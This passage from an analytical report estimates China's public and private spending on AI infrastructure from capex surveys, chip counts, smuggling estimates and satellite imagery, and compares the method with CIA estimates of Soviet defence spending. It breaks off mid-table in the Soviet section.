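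The chip fund shows how hard it is to judge returns afterwards. Wei and colleagues report that its first phase recorded a 125% return on investment between 2014 and 2019, which could mean two things. If the profit was 125% of the cost, the fund earned about 18% a year, assuming it invested everything at the start, and there was little or no subsidy. If the holdings were worth 125% of the cost, it earned about 5% a year on the same assumption, which is less than most private investors would accept on chip start-ups. Even a reliable figure would not be enough to measure the subsidy, which depends on the return the fund could reasonably have expected when it invested.

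The best available test for a subsidy in a state share purchase is whether private investors bought the same shares at the same time and on the same terms. If they did in DeepSeek's first round, the AI fund's 980 million yuan contained no measurable subsidy, although all of it was state money. The test can miss the benefit of state backing, since private investors may pay more for a company because the government has invested in it.

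The same test would apply in the United States. The Wire China describes reports that the Trump administration discussed acquiring stakes in OpenAI and other large AI laboratories. If the government paid the same price as other investors, the purchase would increase the state's share of AI investment without subsidising the laboratories.

### Gulf state money

Gulf governments invest in AI largely through state funds, and much of the money goes abroad. One example is MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that the emirate's sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024. In January 2025, OpenAI named MGX as one of four initial equity funders of Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. MGX has also partnered with BlackRock and Microsoft in a venture that aims to raise $30 billion of equity, or up to $100 billion including debt. In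 October 2025, that venture, MGX and a BlackRock subsidiary agreed to buy the American operator Aligned Data Centers in a deal that valued it at about $40 billion.

None of these figures, which total $640 billion, is the amount MGX has committed. The $500 billion and the $100 billion are targets that include other investors' money and borrowing. The $40 billion overlaps with the $100 billion because the Aligned purchase was the partnership's first investment. The $40 billion is also the price of an existing company, so most of it goes to the previous owners. The amount MGX has paid into the three projects is not public and could be a small fraction of the total.

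Gulf money also complicates comparisons between countries. Abu Dhabi's MGX took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024, which deal databases count as private investment in an American company. Analysts who look for state money behind Chinese venture funds should do the same for American ones, or the two countries' private totals will not be comparable. MGX's investment probably did not subsidise OpenAI if MGX paid the same price as the private investors in the round, unless it accepted a lower return in exchange for something else, such as access to advanced chips or a data centre in the Emirates.

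## What companies report spending on AI infrastructure

A company that buys chips or builds a data centre records the cost as capex, whether the money came from its own profits, a state bank or a guidance fund. Companies' total capex therefore includes state financing that deal databases miss, without anyone having to trace its source. But the total does not show how much of the money came from the state.

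### The Rhodium Group survey

The 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) forecast for Chinese AI capex in 2026 comes from a Rhodium Group survey of 13 companies, published in September 2026. The companies are the large internet and cloud companies Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu; Huawei; the state telecoms operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom; the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax; and GDS, VNET, RangeIDC and Aofei, which run data centres for other firms. The total also seems to include TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which is not one of the 13.

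The 2026 forecast is 103% above the 2025 level, so spending in 2025 was about 460 billion yuan. Rhodium Group expects growth of another 39% in 2027, to about 1.3 trillion yuan ($193 billion). It estimates US data-centre investment at around $800 billion in 2026, so China would be spending about 17% as much that year.

The estimate relies on guidance, meaning what companies tell investors they plan to spend. Spending also depends on how many chips companies can buy. Tencent's capex drifted down in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, so low Chinese capex that year partly reflected export controls rather than a lack of money.

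Separating AI from other capex is hard because a company's headline figure can also include offices, warehouses or mobile-phone masts. Rhodium Group's numbers give some idea of how much this matters. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent a total of 208 billion yuan on capex in the first half of 2026, or about 416 billion at an annual rate. ByteDance's plan for the year is either 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) or $70 billion (roughly 470 billion yuan), according to The Next Web's *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*. At the higher figure, the four companies would account for about 885 billion yuan, leaving under 50 billion of Rhodium Group's total for Huawei, three national telecoms operators and everyone else. That looks too small, so Rhodium Group probably counted only part of some companies' capex as AI or used a lower figure for ByteDance.

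ByteDance is the largest source of uncertainty in the total. It publishes no financial statements, and sources differ on whether the $70 billion is a decision or only a scenario. Rhodium Group names ByteDance's upgraded plan as the biggest contributor to growth in 2026. If the forecast includes the full $70 billion and ByteDance spends only the lower amount, Chinese AI capex would be about $92 billion, under 12% of the American total.

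Moody's, the credit rating agency, similarly expects capex by leading Chinese technology companies to rise from about $65 billion in 2025 to $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, compared with more than $785 billion in 2026 for the six largest American cloud companies (Caixin, 2026). The agreement between the two forecasts suggests the arithmetic is right, but it is weak confirmation because both probably use the same company guidance. Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* also mentions the $70 billion ByteDance plan in its account of the Moody's figures.

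The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, BOFIT (2026), cites an older Rhodium Group estimate that American data-centre investment in 2025 was about ten times the Chinese level. If the ratio fell to just under six to one in 2026 while Chinese spending doubled, American spending would have grown by less than 20%. It grew much faster than that, so the 2025 and 2026 estimates probably define data-centre investment differently.

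### How the companies pay for it

In December 2025, Yicai Global's *China’s Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* reported a UBS Securities analysis that found the big Chinese cloud companies spent 50% of their operating cash flow on capex in the third quarter, compared with 71% for their American counterparts. UBS expected the parent companies to keep funding AI development with their own cash.

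Free cash flow, the cash a business generates after paying for capex, was 170 billion yuan at Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in 2025 and minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. At five American companies, it fell from $191 billion to $14 billion over the same periods. The American companies borrowed a net $163 billion in those six months, mainly by selling long-term bonds. Rhodium Group found that Chinese companies have relied on bank loans and equity instead.

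One of Rhodium Group's explanations for companies' preference for bank loans over bonds is that banks ask for less disclosure than bond investors do and like data centres as collateral. Interest rates are probably not the reason. Huxiu reports that the median rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025, while Tencent and Baidu paid about 2.6% on long-term yuan bonds. The preference for loans makes outside estimates harder, because bond issues come with a public prospectus and bank loans usually do not.

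Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026) describes a three-year dollar loan coordinated by two American banks, Citigroup and JPMorgan Chase. The loan is unsecured and is for projects outside China, according to PYMNTS's *ByteDance Lands $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Advances*, which cites Reuters. Chinese state banks may be among the roughly 30 lenders, but an analyst cannot assume that a Chinese AI company's borrowing is Chinese state financing.

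Companies that only develop models have little collateral and depend on selling shares. Four of them (Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI) raised 9 billion yuan from private investors in 2025. In the first eight months of 2026 they raised 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion), including stock-market listings. That is more than twice the private AI investment Quid recorded for all of China in 2025. Quid leaves out money raised on the stock market, so the two sums are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the 23-to-1 ratio for 2025 is a poor guide to 2026.

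It is unclear how long companies can sustain this spending. All Chinese companies' AI models together bring in about $10.7 billion a year, under 8% of the capex forecast for 2026. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that China's STAR 50 index of technology shares fell 43% between late July and November. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium Group study, told the newspaper that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" than chip shortages. The state could step in, but Rhodium Group expects it to keep concentrating on chips.

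### Why Bank of America's total is higher

In June 2025, Bank of America projected Chinese AI capex of 600–700 billion yuan for that year. That is 140–240 billion yuan more than the figure implied by Rhodium Group's growth rate, and higher than the other estimates for 2025.

| Estimate for 2025 | What it covers | Billion yuan |
|---|---|---|
| UBS Securities | Capex of leading internet companies | About 400 |
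| Rhodium Group, implied | AI capex of the surveyed companies and ByteDance | About 460 |
| Moody's, converted from $65 billion | Capex of leading technology companies | About 470 |
| Renmin University researchers | AI investment by technology giants and telecoms operators | 490 |
| Bank of America | AI capex by companies and government, including energy infrastructure | 600–700 |

Government money is the most likely reason that company reports fall short of national estimates. Fintech News Hong Kong's *China's AI Capex to Hit 700 Billion Yuan in 2025* (2025) attributes up to 400 billion yuan of the forecast total to government, up to 172 billion to internet companies, and the rest to telecoms operators and special-purpose bonds, which local governments sell to pay for particular projects. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reports that Bank of America also expected China to spend a larger share on buildings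 and energy supply than the United States does. A survey of technology companies would miss some of this spending, such as a power line that a grid company builds for a data centre.

Without the 400 billion yuan of government money, Bank of America's total is 200–300 billion, far below Rhodium Group's 460 billion for companies. Bank of America's figure for internet companies, 172 billion, is less than half of what UBS estimated six months later. Bank of America may have counted only the AI part of their capital spending, or its figure may have become outdated as companies raised their plans. Alibaba had announced 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 127 billion a year, and Tencent spent 36.6 billion in the last quarter of 2024. At those rates, the two companies together would have spent more than 172 billion in a year.

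The 400 billion yuan also matches an official figure for something else. *National data infra design underway* (Fan, 2025) reports that Shen Zhulin, deputy head of China's National Data Administration, said in January 2025 that data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year. If Bank of America took its number from there, it treated all investors' spending on data infrastructure as government spending on AI. It would then have counted the telecoms operators twice, once in the official figure and again in the remainder. The match could be a coincidence, but 400 billion yuan would be a third of the government's science spending in 2025, and no official budget total for AI comes close to it.

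Rhodium Group's figure is therefore the better starting point for company spending. Some government spending should be added to it, but probably much less than 400 billion yuan a year.

### The 2 trillion yuan data-centre programme

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that China was preparing to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years, or about 400 billion yuan a year (The Edge Singapore, *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout*). Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that agencies including the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning ministry, were drafting plans for a network of connected computing hubs. State firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the hubs, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the technology. Most of the money would come from sovereign debt and state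 investment funds, and the rest from bank loans and private capital. The plan was still in early discussions, and it excluded spending by private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

The consultancy Trivium China points out in *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) that officials had already given the 2 trillion yuan figure in January 2025, when three agencies issued guidelines on data infrastructure. Those guidelines and the plan Bloomberg reported are probably connected, because the total, the five-year period and the agencies involved match. However, the guidelines cover much more than AI data centres, including a scheme to make China's public, corporate and personal data searchable through one catalogue by 2029, according to CSET's translation, *Guidelines for National Data Infrastructure*. The 2025 figure was also a forecast of the total investment the effort would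 attract, while Bloomberg's sources described a plan that the state would mostly finance. The state may have since adopted the forecast as a budget.

If the state pays for more than half of the spending Bloomberg reported, as Bloomberg's sources imply, its contribution would be above 200 billion yuan (about $30 billion) a year. Not all of that would be new spending, because China Mobile and China Telecom already build data centres and Rhodium Group already counts their AI capex. Using a government bond to pay for a centre China Mobile had already planned would change the source of the money without adding to the total. The state could therefore be adding anywhere from almost nothing to a few hundred billion yuan a year, and Bloomberg's report does not give the breakdown needed to narrow that range.

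Even if all 400 billion yuan were new and came on top of Rhodium Group's forecast for 2026, Chinese spending would be about 1.33 trillion yuan, or $199 billion. That is a quarter of the American figure, compared with a sixth under the forecast alone.

Bloomberg's sources also said that integrating the power grid could raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan. Most of that may also be spending that was already planned. China's grid companies already plan to invest more than 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The companies would build much of that grid even without AI, to serve homes and factories.

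### What company surveys leave out

The 13 companies and ByteDance leave out part of the industry. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity but rents nearly all of it, so the cost of the buildings appears in its landlords' accounts. Some of the largest landlords are not publicly listed. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that GDS and VNET, two of the four data-centre operators in Rhodium Group's survey, won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba placed between 2024 and September 2026. Much of the rest went to companies outside the survey. The omitted spending is probably modest, because ByteDance buys many of its own chips and servers, which cost more than the buildings that house them.

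The survey also leaves out military computing centres and those that local governments build for themselves. If the army pays a surveyed company to build a data centre, the company normally records the payment as revenue and the army owns the asset. Public data provide no good basis for estimating military or local government spending on these centres.

The survey also leaves out chip factories. SMIC is not one of its 13 companies, although state money is concentrated in the chip industry. According to Huxiu, government funds and investment platforms have supplied 47% of the equity invested in AI chips and servers since 2023, and banks, mostly state-owned, have supplied another 14%. Adding the factories' capex to the data centres' would count some spending twice, because chip buyers help pay for the factories through the price of the chips. The survey therefore misses only the costs that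 chip prices do not cover. If a chip costs 100,000 yuan to make and state support lets the maker sell it for 80,000, the buyer's capex understates the resources China used by 20,000 yuan.

Companies can also obtain computing power without any capex of their own. Tencent made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as its capex of 59 billion. Rhodium Group found the prepayments in operating cash flow, so a capex count for that quarter leaves them out. If they were deposits on chips, they will become capex when the chips arrive, but not if they were for renting servers.

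Chinese companies' use of chips abroad distorts comparisons of Chinese and American capex in both directions. Chips that ByteDance rents from an American cloud company count as American capex although a Chinese company uses them, whereas servers that it buys for a data centre in Malaysia count as Chinese capex although they are outside China. In September 2026 Everlyn and colleagues expected Chinese cloud companies' overseas leasing to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts, not counting the hundreds of thousands of chips these companies rent from Western clouds. That forecast may now be too high, because Washington acted in November to restrict such rentals.

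### Idle data centres

Capex includes the cost of data centres that nobody uses. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported a glut of Chinese AI data centres, many far from the technology hubs where the customers are. It cited a finding by the State Information Centre, a government research body, that privately held servers used less than 5% of their processor capacity. That figure is for ordinary processors, not AI chips, and predates the surge in demand of the past two years, so it is weak evidence of how busy AI servers are today.

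Vacancy was still high in September 2026, but Everlyn and colleagues found that there was also a shortage of capacity for AI. Chinese operators built much of the older stock to rent out in small amounts to many customers, so its empty halls are of little use to a large AI developer such as ByteDance, which wants a great deal of power in one place.

Government spending needs a larger discount in the estimates than company spending. If a city spends 1 billion yuan on a computing centre and customers use a fifth of it, 200 million yuan would have bought all the capacity they needed. Companies like Alibaba and ByteDance have their own services to run and are short of chips, so the capacity they buy is much less likely to sit idle. Announced projects need the largest discount, because a developer that cancels a data centre before building it has spent very little.

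Some of the risk of idle chips has moved to leasing companies. In the first half of 2026, 54.3% of new computing-centre projects in China involved lease financing, according to official research data cited by Huxiu. In one common form, the owner buys servers, sells them to a leasing company and rents them back. An owner that spends 100 million yuan on servers can sell them for 80 million, spend that on more servers and sell those for 64 million. Repeated indefinitely, this lets the owner buy 500 million yuan of servers with 100 million of its own money. An analyst who counts both the owner's purchases and the leasing company's would count most of the servers twice.

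A company in Sichuan that bought AI chips this way has gone bankrupt, and 15 licensed leasing companies took losses in the second quarter of 2026. The capex paid for real chips, but their resale value falls quickly and unpredictably as newer models appear.

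## Counting chips and data centres

Researchers can also count the hardware instead of tracing the money. Running a hundred thousand AI chips takes a lot of electricity and cooling, whoever paid for them. Researchers usually estimate how many AI chips China has made, imported and installed, convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), and work out their cost.

The conversion divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's newer B200 comes to about 2.5 H100e and Huawei's Ascend 910C to about 0.76. This leaves out memory and software, which can matter more than arithmetic. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules, rates only 0.15 H100e, although it is arguably better than the H100 at inference (running a finished model for its users). The conversion probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because their software is less mature.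 DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers.

### What China has made, bought and smuggled

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (Aqib Zakaria, April 2026) adds up the computing power that Chinese companies own or can use.

| Source of computing power | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
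| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Huawei made more than three-quarters of the domestic total. Its output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before US controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

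Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 Nvidia H100s and less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Half of them use a slower type of memory that China can make in volume. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. More state money would therefore do little to raise Huawei's output this year, unless it bought more smuggled memory.

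Legal imports are the most reliable part of the count, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Zakaria left out orders for Nvidia's H200 that were still awaiting approval, and these could change the total a lot. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

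Smuggling is much harder to count. One news story, about Supermicro executives accused of a plot to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, raised Zakaria's estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total, 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations:

- The diversion estimate starts from the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left legal supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI discounts these for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scales them up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. The result is about 530,000.
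- The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. The result is about 700,000.

The detection rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and Epoch AI based its central value partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk disagree mostly about which chips were smuggled, with Epoch AI assuming that more of them were recent models.

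Trade statistics provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, where $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e, the $3.2 billion gap would correspond to around 180,000 H100e, though some of it may be ordinary servers. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also traced diverted chips in government records. It considers its tally almost certainly too low because it covers only six months of documents.

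Rented chips are the largest source in ChinaTalk's table and the one Zakaria is least sure of. He estimated the size of foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies, such as one in Malaysia that Oracle and ByteDance use, and applied a multiplier to account for those he had missed. American cloud companies would not tell him how much of their capacity Chinese customers rent.

### What Chinese users would need

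Nick Corvino, also at ChinaTalk, approached the question from the other side, estimating how much computing China's AI models need. He and Zakaria compared results only after both had finished. His calculation has four steps:

1. Serving all of China's AI users would keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Businesses that build AI into their own software account for 50,000 of this, which assumes that they use about 40% as much as American businesses. Some 300 million casual users account for only about 1,000.
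2. Servers sit partly idle at night and keep some capacity spare. If they are busy 55% of the time, serving users takes 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes 298 million H100e-hours a year. Corvino scaled this up from the computing time DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, plus half again because he suspects Chinese laboratories of underreporting. If training chips work four months a year at 80% of capacity, this takes another 128,000.
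4. The minimum is therefore about 558,000 H100e. Corvino assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are in use at a given moment, and dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million.

The match with Zakaria's 2.8 million is weaker evidence than it looks. Using 30% instead of 20% lowers the result to 1.9 million, and using 10% raises it to 5.6 million. Corvino took the 20% from conversations and other people's estimates, and he acknowledges that he and Zakaria could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

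The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. The 558,000 already includes servers waiting for requests and training chips that are idle between runs. About 271,000 H100e are working at any given time: 237,000 serving users and 34,000 training, averaged over the year. If 20% of all chips are working, the total is about 1.4 million, half of Corvino's figure. For his 2.8 million to be right, four out of five chips would have to be in transit, in reserve or not yet in regular service, which seems too many for a country short of chips.

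An official figure provides another check on the number of chips inside China. A reader of ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second). If officials counted 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 runs at about one petaflop, that is roughly 1.6 million H100e, close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million without rented chips. If they counted 8-bit arithmetic, it is only about 0.8 million.

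### China's share of the world's computing

Epoch AI's import database, introduced in October 2026, uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips end up. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72% is in the United States.

Other published shares range from about 9% to 15%. The highest comes from the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which explains the assumptions behind the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*.

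| Estimate | What it counts | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, for its 2025 scenario | Advanced computing power | 15% |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | Chips in China and chips rented abroad | 14% |
| ChinaTalk, without rented chips | Chips in China | 9% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026, implied by its smuggling estimate | Chips in China at the end of 2025 | 9% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% |

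ChinaTalk describes its 14% as about an eighth, but 2.8 million out of a world total of 20 million is closer to a seventh. Most of the spread between estimates comes from rented chips, which an estimate can assign to their owner's country, their user's country or the country where they are located. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts by ownership, so it gives little information about what Chinese developers can use.

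Some analysts instead give a ratio to the United States. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at 9 to 1, while the import database implies about 7 to 1.

These shares go out of date quickly, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Huawei's 2026 output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so the share of the world's computing power located in China will probably fall below 9% unless imports or smuggling make up the difference.

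### What satellite images show

Counts of chips sold do not show whether anyone has installed them. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems. Satellite images can help identify more clusters, since a data centre full of AI chips gives off a great deal of heat.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI examined one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have few or no cooling towers on their roofs, so they probably do not hold powerful AI chips. In the other zones, Epoch AI identified the type, size and number of cooling units on four finished buildings. It calculated how much heat these units could remove, which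 implied that the servers could use 286 megawatts of power.

The images also contain clues about which buildings were running. Water vapour was visible above a cooling tower at one building, and fans on others left coloured traces because they were turning. Epoch AI concluded that three of the four buildings were operating.

Images do not show which chips a data centre contains. Epoch AI inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips are installed four months after sale. It also assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, the reported rate for the area. It estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

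That is about 7% of the computing power at the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has around 1.1 million H100e, about 60% of ChinaTalk's April estimate for all the chips in China.

The 7% figure compares single sites, and most of China's computing is elsewhere. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100e at another site in Inner Mongolia. Together the two sites hold at most a ninth of the chips in ChinaTalk's count for China. Epoch AI lists ByteDance as the owner of the VNET site's chips but marks this as speculative. If those chips are Nvidia's rather than Huawei's, the same power supply would support considerably more computing.

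Announced data centres are much less reliable evidence. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, on a schedule that depends on Huawei's production. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Adding the announced chips to Huawei's output would count them twice.

### From chips to money

Multiplying ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e by an American price gives a simple estimate of their cost. Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 and delivers about 2.5 H100e, or about $16,000 per H100e. At that price, all the chips would cost about $45 billion. The table instead uses a more accurate price for each source.

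| Source of computing power | H100e | Cost at $16,000 each ($ billion) | Cost at closer prices ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Chinese makers | 904,000 | 14.5 | 36 |
| H20s | 224,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Other legal imports | 239,000 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 7.2 | 11–14.5 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 45 | 69–72 |

Chinese chips provide less computing power per dollar. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000. The chip is about half as fast as an H100, so one H100-equivalent (H100e) costs about $40,000. No official price exists, and the older Ascends that make up most of the total may have cost more or less.

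H100 equivalents (H100e) can be a very misleading measure of spending on chips. For example, Chinese companies paid almost $18 billion for H20s, or about $80,000 per H100e, because they wanted the chips' fast memory. Buyers in China may also pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips.

Rented chips are excluded because they belong to foreign cloud companies. Counting them as zero is slightly too low, however, because ChinaTalk's figure includes some data centres that Chinese companies built abroad themselves.

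These costs cover only the chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site's total cost, including buildings, power and cooling, at $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100e. The equivalent figure for the VNET site is $68,000. Both sites come to about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of construction, so Epoch AI seems to have calculated the costs from power capacity rather than from Chinese prices. If building is cheaper in China, the estimates are too high.

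Valuing the Chinese chips at $68,000–79,000 and the others at the cost of the chips alone gives a total of about $94–108 billion. Most of this spending came after early 2024, when Huawei's 910B and 910C entered production. Chinese companies' reported AI capex was about $64 billion in 2025 alone. Explaining the chips in China therefore does not require large spending beyond what the companies report, though the prices are too uncertain to rule out a smaller hidden amount.

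### How much spending could go unnoticed

If China were secretly spending another $100 billion a year on AI data centres, it could buy about 1.3 million H100e of Chinese chips a year at $79,000 per H100e, about 1.4 times Huawei's entire expected output for 2026. If it bought smuggled chips instead, at $24,000–32,000 per H100e, it could buy 3–4 million H100e a year, around twice as many as ChinaTalk counted in the whole country. A programme of that size would be very hard to hide from chipmakers, customs records and satellites all at once.

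Smaller sums could escape notice. If smuggling was at the top of Epoch AI's range, China has about 940,000 H100e more than the central estimate. At grey-market prices, those chips would have cost $23–30 billion over 2024 and 2025, or $11–15 billion a year, not including the buildings that house them. Some of this spending may already appear in the capex of the companies that bought them. Hidden spending on chips is therefore more likely to be in the low tens of billions of dollars a year than in the hundreds.

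The limit applies only to working computers, so it does not cover buildings without AI chips, such as those in Horinger's northern zone, or power lines to data centres still under construction.

Counting chips and data centres also leaves out spending on researchers' pay, software and data. A state grant that doubles a laboratory's salaries would not change the number of chips in the country.

Chip factories are probably the largest omission from a count of chips and data centres, because the money is spent years before the chips come out. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's leading memory maker, to raise its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Much of the spending on that expansion comes before the memory is made, but a count of AI chips will reflect it only when Huawei and its rivals ship the processors that use the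 memory.

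## Earlier estimates of hidden state spending, checked afterwards

Researchers can rarely check an estimate of a rival state's hidden spending, because the state keeps the records. The Soviet military budget is the main exception. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated it for four decades by counting equipment and multiplying the counts by prices, much as analysts now estimate the cost of China's AI chips. The Soviet government published new figures in 1989, and other evidence appeared after the Soviet Union collapsed.

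### How the CIA priced the Soviet armed forces

The published Soviet defence budget stayed at 17–18 billion roubles a year through the 1970s and early 1980s. In 1980 that was 2.8% of gross national product (GNP), the country's total output, which was far too little for armed forces on that scale. The economic historian Mark Harrison describes the CIA's alternative, which it called the building-block method, in *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (2003):

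1. Analysts used intelligence to estimate how many weapons, soldiers and other resources the Soviet forces bought or used each year.
2. They gave each item a dollar price from a fixed base year.
3. They multiplied quantities by prices and added up the results.
4. To get a total in roubles, they used Soviet prices where they knew them and elsewhere converted the dollar values at estimated dollar–rouble ratios.

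The CIA used money because it had no other way to add missiles to planes and men, and because better weapons usually cost more.

The invented example below prices the same force in both currencies.

| Item | Quantity | Dollar price | Dollar total | Rouble price | Rouble total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,000 | $1 million | $1 billion | 500,000 | 500 million |
| Soldiers, one year | 100,000 | $20,000 | $2 billion | 2,000 | 200 million |
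| Total | | | $3 billion | | 700 million |

The dollar total is useful for comparing the size of two armed forces, but it can exaggerate the threat from a conscript army. The Soviet Union used many soldiers because they were cheap. If it had paid American wages, it would probably have hired fewer people and bought more machines. The dollar estimate of Soviet spending also depends on American pay. A 10% pay rise for American soldiers would add $200 million, or nearly 7%, to the example total without any change in the Soviet Union. Defense and the National Interest, a defence commentary site, makes this criticism of a chart that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger used in January 1982 to justify a large increase in American military spending.

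The rouble total is better for measuring the burden on the Soviet economy, but it can mislead people about the threat. Suppose analysts learn that a tank costs 1 million roubles, not 500,000. Their estimate of the total rises from 700 million to 1.2 billion roubles, although the army has no more tanks. In an economy of 10 billion roubles, the estimated military burden rises from 7% to 12%.

### The 1976 revision

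Something similar happened in May 1976, when the CIA published a major reassessment. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, gives the old and new figures in constant 1970 prices.

| | Earlier estimate | 1976 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in 1970 (billion roubles) | 29 | 40–50 |
| Spending in 1975 (billion roubles) | 34 | 55–60 |
| Growth a year | 3% | 4–5% |
| Share of GNP | Under 8% | 11–13% |

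The CIA attributed about 90% of the increase to a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, not to finding larger programmes. For 1975 the increase was 21–26 billion roubles, so larger programmes would account for only 2–3 billion of it. The estimated dollar cost of the same forces barely changed, which fits this explanation because it was calculated from the same counts at American prices.

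Noren worked on these estimates and later defended them. The agency's critics said the CIA raised its figure because it had obtained a Soviet budget total of about 50 billion roubles for 1970, while the CIA maintained that its repricing would have produced the increase anyway. The critics' account would make the CIA look worse, but it would not mean that there were more weapons, since a budget total does not show how many tanks the money bought.

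The revision damaged confidence in the estimates. A Pentagon official told an outside review panel that distrust was growing, and a Senate staff member complained of sudden large shifts. According to Noren, this happened just as better technical intelligence was improving the CIA's information about the size and equipment of Soviet forces.

The CIA's next mistake was to keep reporting until 1982 that Soviet defence spending was growing by 4–5% a year. In April 1981 a study that drew on more than 40 research projects concluded that spending would have to rise through the 1980s to support all the programmes under way. But when analysts looked again in 1982, they found that weapons purchases had been flat since 1975 and that growth in total spending had slowed. The CIA published the lower estimates in 1983, after an internal review of the physical quantities behind them. Analysts had expected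 the Soviet Union to keep buying at its earlier pace, and this seems to have caused more of the error than prices did.

### What Moscow disclosed

In March 1989, the Soviet defence minister was still claiming that the military received 3% of GNP, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. In May, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a 1989 defence budget of 77.3 billion roubles, nearly four times the 20.2 billion published before. Russian officials later released figures for earlier years on the same basis, which Harrison compares with the Western estimates for 1980.

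| Estimate for 1980 | Billion roubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
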